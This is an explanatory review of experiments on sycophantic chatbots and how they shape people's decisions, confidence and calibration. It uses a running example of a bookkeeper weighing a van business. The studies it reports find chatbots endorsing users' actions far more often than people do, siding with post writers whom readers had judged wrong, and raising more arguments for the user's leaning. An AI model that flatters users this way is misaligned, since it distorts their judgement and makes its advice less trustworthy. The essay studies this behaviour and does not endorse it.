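Suppose Ana is leaning towards leaving her job. If a chatbot gives her mostly reasons to leave, she may resign next month instead of first trying out the van on a few Saturdays. Another bookkeeper with the same savings but more doubts might get mostly reasons to stay, and drop the idea. If chatbots have this effect, people who start with opposite leanings will end up further apart than if they had decided alone. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives some support for this by showing that examples chosen to fit a guess make people surer of it.

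Two research teams tested this and got seemingly opposite results. In one team's experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain they had done nothing wrong. In the other team's experiment, a chatbot that favoured each user's side still brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

### Personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of every post,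 but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

The researchers then ran three experiments to see how this affects people. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the writer's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version of this chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

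In all three experiments, people who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right (by 62%, 43% and 25%) and were less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends (by 28%, 21% and 10%). The effects were smallest in the live conversations about real conflicts, where people rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends on a seven-point scale. People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and about 75% of those who got disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones.

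These are large differences, but they are between two chatbots. In the live conversations, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right, and people with the disapproving one at about 4.2. The experiments had no group that talked to nobody, so they can't show how much of the gap came from the sycophantic chatbot making people more certain they were right and how much from the disapproving one making them less certain. They had no neutral chatbot either, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

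It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, since the chatbot and the researchers had only one person's account. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that sycophancy distorts judgement, because the forum's readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. But people may judge a stranger's quarrel differently from their own.

The content of the replies seems to have mattered more than their tone. Neither a warmer, more human style nor telling people that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect.

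Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The neutral chatbot ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a second step removed any approving language from its answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, but this result suggests that much of the difference between their two chatbots may have come from the disapproving one.

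Ibrahim and colleagues also had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People who used the sycophantic version were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, and no less humble about what they knew. But they reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice.

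In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough (by 0.26 SD). For Ana, this could matter more than any change in her opinion of the van. She might feel she has talked the plan through, and never mention it to the friend who knows the town is about to close its bicycle lanes.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

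Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with not using one. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each worked through ten tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from an earlier paper by other researchers, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result. In one task, people split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In others, they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, worked out how much tax someone owed, or said how strongly they supported a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

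In every task, people read about a decision and said which way they were leaning, for example towards savings or towards the fund. They were then randomly assigned to go straight to their final choice, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, from 2024, or GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Each conversation opened with a message stating the person's leaning and lasted about three minutes. The more sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

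Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It raised 63% more arguments for the option the user was leaning towards than against it.

To measure the effect on choices, the researchers put all the tasks on one scale, using the standard deviation of choices made without a chatbot. They then calculated the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings. This gap should grow if a chatbot pushes everyone further in the direction they already favour.

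| Before the final choice | Arguments on the user's side | Gap between opposite leanings |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 SD |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 SD |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. Both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. For example, if people deciding alone would put $700 into the stock fund when they lean towards it and $300 when they lean towards savings, a reduction of a fifth would narrow the $400 gap to about $320.

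With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap between the two sides was almost the same as with no chatbot, and the small difference could easily be chance. The extra sycophancy therefore affected choices by cancelling nearly all of the convergence seen with the less sycophantic chatbot. It did not push people further apart than they would have been on their own, but it made each side slightly more confident in its own leaning (by about 0.06 SD).

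Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted a different result, that an ordinary, sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The researchers answered questions about sycophancy before making this prediction, which may have made them more pessimistic. But economists and computer scientists gave similar answers, and so did senior and junior researchers.

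The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The gap grew by a marginally significant amount in one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

The 0.22 SD figure is probably somewhat too high, because three of the tasks offered only two options, and in those tasks anything that makes people's answers more random will shrink the gap. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other would choose an option, random answers pull both figures towards 50%. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's certainty about which option was right, the average gap across all the tasks shrank by about 0.14 SD, which is still clearly different from zero.

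A smaller gap is also not always an improvement. Someone with three children and no savings should perhaps be more cautious with money than someone with savings and no children. If similar advice from a chatbot moves both towards the middle, one or both may end up with a choice that suits them less well. Only seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, so only those can show directly whether people chose better. In those tasks, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD.

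### Do people discount the flattery?

One-sided advice brought people's views closer together, which is puzzling. If people had simply added up the arguments, a list with 63% more reasons for their own side should have pushed them further towards it.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it. In a simplified version of their model, a chatbot that didn't care what the user wanted would give a plan a score of s. It adds b points because the user likes the plan, and the user expects it to add e points. The user sees a score of s + b, subtracts e, and concludes that the plan deserves

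s + b − e

Suppose Ana's plan deserves 4 out of 10 and the chatbot gives it a 6. If she expects two points of flattery, she subtracts them, gets 4, and has learned as much as she would have from an impartial adviser. If the chatbot adds four points instead and she still subtracts two, she will think the plan deserves a 6. The same happens if the chatbot adds two points and she expects no flattery. In this model, only flattery that people don't expect can mislead them.

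Several results fit this explanation. People's choices converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot, which probably flattered them more than they were used to. People who used AI less than once a week also converged less, perhaps because they had not yet learned how much chatbots flatter. People also seem to have taken real information from the conversations. Their choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, raised a greater share of opposing arguments, or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it.

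Tests of other explanations found little support for them. Longer conversations were not associated with more convergence, so extra time to think is probably not the reason. If people had already thought of the reasons on their own side, opposing arguments might have mattered more than supporting ones, but they did not seem to. Nor did praise seem to make criticism easier to accept. These findings are correlations within the experiment, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison with no chatbot.

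The result for infrequent users also has another possible explanation. People who used AI at least weekly found the conversations 0.43 SD more useful, so they may have taken the chatbot's advice more seriously. Asking people how much flattery they expected would have been a more direct test, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not do so.

Other research gives some reason to doubt that people correct for flattery by the right amount. In Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Dan Jurafsky, who worked on the experiments about personal conflicts, says users know that chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. People in those experiments rated the sycophantic and disapproving chatbots as equally objective. People who discussed politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* also saw the sycophantic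 chatbots as unbiased. It is hard to see how people could discount flattery by the right amount when the advice seems impartial to them, unless they do it unconsciously.

Subtracting the flattery also works only if the score still depends on the plan. If a chatbot gave every plan a 9, users couldn't use the score to tell good plans from bad ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots were not this indiscriminate, since even the more sycophantic one raised some arguments against the user's leaning, and the ordinary one raised quite a few.

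### Do the experiments conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the teams made different comparisons. The table also includes the experiments on political issues and Naveed and Fain's experiment, in which people discussed policy questions with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

| Source | Subject | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Sycophantic or disapproving replies | People felt more in the right after sycophantic replies |
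| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | No increase in blame for the other person |
| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | Political issues | Sycophantic chatbot or a chat about pets | Views became more extreme and more certain |
| The same | Political issues | Ordinary chatbot or a chat about pets | No effect on views |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Chatbots with four levels of sycophancy | Opinions changed about equally often |
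| Conlon and Schwardmann | Thirty short decisions | Ordinary chatbot or none | Opposite sides moved closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Thirty short decisions | More sycophantic chatbot or none | Hardly any change in the gap |

Like Cheng and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people end up more attached to their own side after a more sycophantic conversation than after a less sycophantic one. The more sycophantic of their two chatbots left people 0.18 SD further apart. From that comparison alone, they could have reported that sycophancy drives people apart. Only their comparison with no chatbot shows that people can still be better off with a somewhat sycophantic chatbot than with none.

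The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues mostly asked people how right they felt and what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, many of which affected how much money people received. A chatbot could easily change people's answers to those questions without changing their choices. The more sycophantic chatbot in the 30 tasks did roughly that, making people slightly surer of their leaning but hardly changing what they chose.

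Naveed and Fain's results are less clear. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and this did not depend significantly on how sycophantic the chatbot was. Opinions moved away from the neutral midpoint in 28% of discussions with the ordinary version and 19% with a version told to put accuracy before agreement. People became less confident in 4% of discussions with the ordinary version and 14% with the accuracy version, though the evidence for this difference is borderline. The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate effect on opinions. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version was better than none.

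Differences in subject matter could be more important. In the 30 tasks, the description of the decision gave the chatbot most of the relevant information, and in some tasks it could calculate the answer. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only one side's account, so people can't recover the other side's from the conversation, however well they allow for flattery.

Ana's decision involves both. Her break-even figure doesn't depend on how she feels about the van, but a chatbot with no other source on her town's commuters has to rely on her hopeful description of them. The convergence in the 30 tasks is therefore better evidence about the arithmetic in her plan than about her view of the market.

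Ana may also be more attached to her plan than the participants were to their leanings. They stated their leanings just after reading about each decision, and most had no reason beyond a dollar or two to care whether they were right. Ana may have been imagining the van for a year and told her friends about it. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy might have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity. Their moral tasks weakly suggest this, since the convergence there was small and could be due to chance, but it did not differ significantly from the convergence in other tasks.

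To settle this question, researchers would need to recruit people who are about to make a real decision of their own and randomly assign some of them to discuss it with an ordinary chatbot. None of the experiments in the table did this. Until one does, it seems reasonable to expect that an ordinary chatbot usually helps with short decisions that depend on facts, and to be much less sure that it helps with plans people are already strongly attached to.

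### Do users want more flattery?

Even if today's chatbots do little harm to decisions, companies might make them more sycophantic if users preferred it. Cheng and colleagues found signs that they do. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice.

In early 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations about a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who picked another version to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

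Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra sycophancy. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a choice that took effect for a small random group. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they go against the idea that people always want more sycophancy. The newer GPT-5.2 had a larger advantage over GPT-4o, 0.18 points for usefulness and 0.12 for enjoyment.

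Naveed and Fain's results help to reconcile these findings. People rated the version that put accuracy first lowest for respect, and trusted it less than the ordinary version (3.7 against 4.3 out of 5). But the two versions instructed to be sycophantic scored no better than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust. People seem to prefer an agreeable chatbot to a neutral or critical one, but ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as people want.

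The same researchers also tested whether people got better results from the chatbots they liked. They had 198 people write two emails, such as a complaint about a noisy neighbour, and revise them after feedback from one of the four versions. People added about 15 words on average after feedback from the accuracy-first version, and about 7 after feedback from the milder of the two sycophantic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the final emails without being told which version people had used, and its grades did not differ significantly between versions. However, the emails were easy to write, which left little room for better feedback to improve them.

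*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a similar pattern in three collections of people's choices between chatbot answers, a kind of data that companies can use to train chatbots. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. People who prefer a validating answer are therefore not always choosing flattery. For example, Ana is right to prefer the answer that confirms her break-even figure if the figure is correct.

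People's choices about when to use a chatbot also suggest that they want more than approval. Across the 30 tasks, they were more likely to ask to talk to one when the task was complex or had a correct answer, and less likely when it was a moral task. They did not ask more often in tasks where talking to the chatbot produced less convergence.

There is no sign so far that chatbots in general are becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some that were current in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024, and about three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. This test covers only each model's first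 reply about a short, defined decision, so a model that did well on it could still become more agreeable over an hour of conversation about something the user badly wants to do.

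## Do people judge their AI-assisted decisions with the right confidence?

Talking with a chatbot can make people more confident in a decision without changing it, as the more sycophantic chatbot did in Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks. Whether the added confidence does any harm depends on how often people are right.

### When is more confidence justified?

Suppose a hundred people like Ana each have a business plan and are 60% sure that it would make money, and 60 of the businesses would. A business that makes money leaves its owner $10,000 better off after a year than staying in the old job, and one that fails leaves them $20,000 worse off. Starting a business therefore pays on average only if the chance of success is above two in three, so all hundred are right to keep their jobs.

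Everyone then talks to a chatbot, comes away 80% sure and resigns. The result depends on what the chatbot did to the plans.

| | Confidence | Businesses that make money | Average result per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 60% | 60 of 100, if started | $0, since nobody starts |
| The chatbot improves the plans | 80% | 80 of 100 | $4,000 gain |
| The chatbot only reassures people | 80% | 60 of 100 | $2,000 loss |

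Nobody in the group can tell from their confidence which kind of conversation they had. Too little confidence would also cost them money. If the chatbot improved their plans but they stayed only 60% sure, they would keep their jobs and miss the $4,000.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, report an experiment in which confidence rose while accuracy fell. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, participants first saw a chart of the recent price, which had risen a lot, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss it in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. This version of ChatGPT had no live market data. Afterwards,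 everyone made a second forecast.

People who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while people who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. When the forecasts were checked a month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, and the peer groups' second forecasts were more accurate than their first. The researchers treated a forecast with decimals, such as $135.20 instead of $135, as a sign of confidence. ChatGPT users gave such forecasts more often after their consultation, and people in the peer groups gave them less often.

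The accuracy result is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because 300 people were forecasting a single outcome. If both groups had started with an average forecast of $130, the ChatGPT users would have ended at $135.11 and the peer groups at $127.80. The ChatGPT users' average would have been closer to any final price above about $131.50, so the same conversations could have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser in a month when Nvidia did well.

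The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without ChatGPT or peers. A second look at a steep price chart might by itself make people more cautious, which could explain some of the peer groups' improvement. If so, ChatGPT raised its users' estimates by more than $5.11, because they had a second look too. The experiment shows that the two groups' revisions differed by $7.31, but not how much of that difference came from ChatGPT and how much from the peers.

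Counting decimals is a rough way to measure confidence, because a manager may have copied $135.20 from ChatGPT's answer, and a group that compromises may prefer a round number. A more direct measure would have been to ask people for a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the price.

### Did the model's optimism pass to the managers?

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT projected Nvidia's past rise into the future, and that its detailed, confident answers impressed the managers. They also suggest that people are wary of a soaring price, and that they tone down bold forecasts in front of others to avoid seeming naive. With only two groups, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

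Independent evidence suggests that LLMs are too optimistic about shares. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) picked 500 random combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the stock's monthly returns over the previous ten years and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the past returns it was given averaged 1.38% and the stocks actually returned an average of 1.12%. Compounded over a year, the average forecast would produce a gain of about 27%, compared with about 14% for the average actual return.

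GPT-4o also gave ranges that should have contained the outcome 80% of the time, but they did so only 69% of the time. A simple range based on the stock's own history contained it 78% of the time. More of GPT-4o's misses came from large gains than from large losses, so it understated how often a stock rises sharply, even though its forecasts were too high on average.

In a second test, GPT-4o ranked the ten unnamed stocks in each of 1,283 sets by their expected return over the next week, using the previous 12 weeks of data. It put the most weight on the latest returns. Since stocks that have just risen tend to fall back slightly in the short run, the stocks it ranked higher did worse on average. GPT-4o did much the same with price charts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced similar forecasts for the market as a whole. Of several prompts that warned GPT-4o about these errors,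 the best reduced its tendency to follow trends by about 30%.

This fits the Nvidia result, since a model that follows trends would forecast further gains for a stock that has risen steeply. But Chen and colleagues did not test users. People also follow trends when they forecast share prices, so ChatGPT's answers may have given the managers a reason to do what they already felt like doing.

It is harder to blame the model's overconfidence for people's, because executives seem to be more overconfident on their own. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk by Green, an earlier survey found that executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. GPT-4o's ranges did so 69% of the time, although the two groups of forecasts covered different periods. An executive who copied GPT-4o's ranges might well become better calibrated, but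 one who copied only its central forecast would adopt its optimism without its range of uncertainty.

The managers' chat logs could help answer the question. If ChatGPT's optimistic answers made the managers more optimistic, those who received higher figures from it should have raised their own forecasts more.

### Estimating one's own score

A more direct way to study confidence is to ask people how well they did on a test. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. In their second experiment, 245 people answered with help from GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and 207 answered without AI. The researchers promised everyone extra money for accurately estimating their own score.

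| | Correct answers out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People who used GPT-4o estimated their scores 3.5 points higher than people without it did, and they actually scored 3.6 points higher, so their extra confidence was justified. Both groups were badly overconfident, but GPT-4o did not make this worse.

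Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, gives a different impression. Its headline fits the first experiment better. All 246 people in that experiment used GPT-4o, and on average they scored 12.98 but guessed 16.50. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had earlier taken the same test without AI, and estimated that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with GPT-4o. But the earlier participants were not paid for accurate estimates, and they may have differed in other ways. The second experiment gives a better comparison because both groups were recruited together.

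People also rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". With GPT-4o, their ratings averaged about 85 out of 100 and they got 67% of the answers right. Without it, their ratings averaged about 75 and they got 49% right. The ratings were not probabilities, so comparing them with accuracy is only suggestive, but the comparison gives no sign that GPT-4o made calibration worse.

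People's confidence ratings did little to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Between a question they got right and one they got wrong, people with GPT-4o were more confident about the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 61% for people without it and 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o raised confidence in wrong answers about as much as in right ones.

Many participants were in effect estimating GPT-4o's score when they estimated their own. In the first experiment, 59% described relying on it heavily, and about three quarters of all messages largely copied the question. These participants thought GPT-4o alone would have got nearly 18 answers right, but it averaged 13.65. They overestimated both the model and themselves by about four points. If Ana trusts a plan because a chatbot wrote it, her confidence can be no more accurate than her estimate of how often chatbots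 are right about businesses like hers.

People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The researchers did not ask the group without AI about their technical understanding, so people who report more of it may overestimate themselves whether or not they use a chatbot.

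*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a newer experiment, also found no clear effect of AI on self-assessment, although its participants underestimated themselves rather than overestimating. The 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. The group without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and the group with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The differences among the five groups could be due to chance, and so could the differences in how well participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

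### Certainty after a flattering conversation

GPT-4o did help the people taking the law school test. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues instead studied conversations designed to support whatever the user believed. In the first of three experiments, 1,083 participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat. Some talked to GPT-4o without special instructions, some to a version told to validate their view, and some to a version told to challenge it. A control group chatted about dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third had 1,183 participants.

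Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty by about 4.0 percentage points and made their attitudes 2.7 points more extreme. The chatbot that challenged them made their attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. These changes are small, but they came from one brief conversation.

Questions about gun control have no agreed right answers, so the experiments can't measure calibration by comparing people's confidence with how many answers they got right. But the chatbot would have supported the opposite opinion just as readily, so its support gave no one a reason to become more certain.

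People's views of themselves are a clearer case of unjustified confidence. After talking to sycophantic chatbots, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. But a chatbot agreeing with everything someone says about healthcare policy is no evidence that the person is more empathetic than others. If the same thing happens when people discuss plans, Ana might think more highly of her own judgement as well as of the van, and check her next idea less carefully. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was making a plan.

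### When AI help improved forecasts

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, got the opposite result from the Nvidia experiment. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of commercial flights worldwide. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model released that month, which was instructed to follow the habits of the best human forecasters. Another group had GPT-4 Turbo instructed to be overconfident and neglect how often similar things had happened before. The control group had DaVinci-003, an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

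Average errors were 24% smaller with the careful assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one than in the control group. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance, and it depended heavily on one question about Bitcoin. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

When the researchers gave the biased assistant the six questions directly, all its forecasts were too high, two of them by more than 300%. The table compares its errors with those of the people who used it, in units of the control group's standard deviation for each question.

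| Question | Biased assistant's own forecast | Users' average error | Control group's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 13% too high | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea | 471% too high | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 57% too high | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights | 46% too high | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| AI papers published in December | 322% too high | 0.47 | 0.68 |
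| Roubles per US dollar | 70% too high | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Users did worse than the control group on only one question, the exchange rate. People who use a biased model therefore don't simply adopt its bias. These users may have asked for background facts instead of a forecast, or ignored figures that looked absurd.

The main difference from the Nvidia experiment is probably how much people knew at the start. Few people have any idea how much computing power the Bitcoin network uses, and some guesses were wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. Even a poor forecast can improve on such guesses if it is roughly the right size. The managers had a chart showing the current share price, which is a good forecast for the next month, so ChatGPT had little to add and could easily make their forecasts worse.

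Other differences make the comparison less certain. Schoenegger and colleagues had people forecast six outcomes instead of one, and they compared a strong model with a weak one instead of with a discussion. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment does not isolate why accuracy improved. The experiment also did not measure how sure people were of their six forecasts, so it can't show whether their confidence rose with their accuracy.

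If a chatbot's benefit depends on starting knowledge, it should help Ana most where she knows almost nothing, perhaps on the cost of van insurance, and least on how many repairs she can do in a day, which she knows from experience.

### Learning from a cautious AI

AI can also improve calibration, at least in one narrow task. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 beginners looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was of a type that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then practised with a program trained to classify images, which was right 94% of the time. Finally, they judged more cells without it.

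The researchers showed the classifier's output in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were often closer to 50% than its accuracy justified. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were usually near 0% or 100%. A third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

At the start, people in all three groups were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were below 10% or above 90%. Only those who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between the probability they stated and how often they were right fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. They seem mostly to have become less certain about everything, which helped because they had been too certain. Getting better at recognising the cells does not explain the improvement, since accuracy rose by three or four points in every group.

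People may adopt the level of confidence they see. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence moved towards an AI's average confidence, making calibration worse for the majority, who were already overconfident. If chatbots have the same effect, the tone of their answers could matter even when the content is right. Calling Ana's plan "strong" would tend to raise her confidence in it, while giving it a 55% chance of success would tend to lower it. But an image classifier is very different from a chatbot, and the participants judged hundreds of cells, whereas Ana's resignation is probably a one-time decision.

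### What Ana can infer from feeling surer

Feeling surer after a conversation is evidence for a plan only if people with good plans feel surer afterward more often than people with bad ones. Suppose Ana starts out 50% sure that the van is a good plan. If a chatbot reassures 90% of people with good plans and 30% of people with bad ones, feeling surer should raise her estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If it reassures 80% of people with bad plans instead, her estimate should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

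Nobody has measured these two percentages for business plans. They probably vary with the topic of the conversation. People who took the law school test with GPT-4o were right to be more confident, because its knowledge improved their answers. People in the number-rule task of *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also became slightly surer with an ordinary chatbot, although very few found the rule.

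So Ana would do better to ask what made her more confident. If the chatbot found that she had counted her insurance twice, and she can see the correction in her own figures, she has good reason to be more confident, because the check could also have shown that her plan was worse than she thought. If she was persuaded by three paragraphs it wrote about commuters in her town, she should return to roughly her earlier estimate, because it could have written them about almost any town.

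## How does a chatbot compare with a colleague or an expert?

Ana could also talk her plan over with a friend, or pay an adviser who has helped others start small businesses. In a large trial at one company, employees working alone with a chatbot produced proposals about as good as those from pairs of colleagues working without one. There is much less evidence on experts, and hardly any of it concerns business plans.

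### A day of product development at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) compared a chatbot with a human colleague on real business problems. Between May and July 2024, 791 Procter & Gamble employees each spent a day in an online workshop, looking for a new product, package or way of selling for their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development, which is how the company usually staffs early product work. Participants had an incentive to do well because the best proposals would go to senior managers.

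The chatbot was based on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July workshop, and those who used it got an hour of training beforehand. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which group each came from.

| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Quality, against one person without AI | Average length | Share in the top 10% |
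|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – | 381 words | 5.8% |
| A pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 SD | 412 words | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 SD | 886 words | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 SD | 925 words | 15.0% |

All three gains in quality are statistically significant, with scores about 6%, 10% and 10% higher. But each estimate is uncertain by a little over 0.2 SD either way, so one person with AI may do somewhat better than a pair without it, or slightly worse. Pairs with AI did not do significantly better than pairs without it.

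AI added 0.37 SD for people working alone but about 0.15 SD for pairs. The researchers suggest that roughly 60% of the solo gain came from AI doing what a colleague would otherwise have done. They call this split indicative, and it remains uncertain because the gain for pairs could be due to chance.

Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, so the experts might have been rewarding length, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher, and correcting for typing errors barely changed the results. The five initial ideas, which came before any full proposal, were also better with AI. Many people kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, while others kept none. The average gain therefore mixes proposals that AI largely wrote with proposals that people wrote after consulting it.

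The experts also rated the AI-assisted proposals higher for novelty and business potential, but no higher for feasibility. Feasibility matters for someone like Ana, who has to carry out her own plan.

A pair also uses twice as much labour as one person. Diehl and Stroebe compared groups with the same number of people working separately, but the Procter & Gamble trial did not. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two people's separate proposals will average 0.56 SD above the mean, which is more than the 0.24 SD that pairs gained by working together. This calculation overstates the advantage of working separately, because part of the spread in scores is disagreement between judges, and someone would have to recognise the better proposal. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an ordinary pair is the best use of two people.

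### What a colleague adds depends on what the colleague knows

Among participants who regularly developed new products as part of their job, using AI while working alone raised the quality of proposals by 0.43 SD, and working with a colleague without AI raised it by 0.31 SD. Among those who seldom did such work, AI raised quality by 0.32 SD, but a colleague who also seldom did it raised quality by only 0.02 SD.

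Fewer proposals came from people in this position, so the 0.02 SD estimate could easily be off by 0.4 SD or more. If the pattern is real, though, a chatbot would help Ana more than a friend who has never run a business, and possibly about as much as a friend who has.

AI also made specialists' proposals more balanced. The experts rated how technical each proposal was on a seven-point scale. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff proposed ideas about marketing and selling. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

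Something similar happened in pairs. Without AI, their proposals clustered at the technical or commercial end, perhaps because the more influential partner got their way. With AI, more proposals fell in between. Experts scored these balanced proposals about the same as the others, but balance may matter more later, when a company has to both make the product and sell it.

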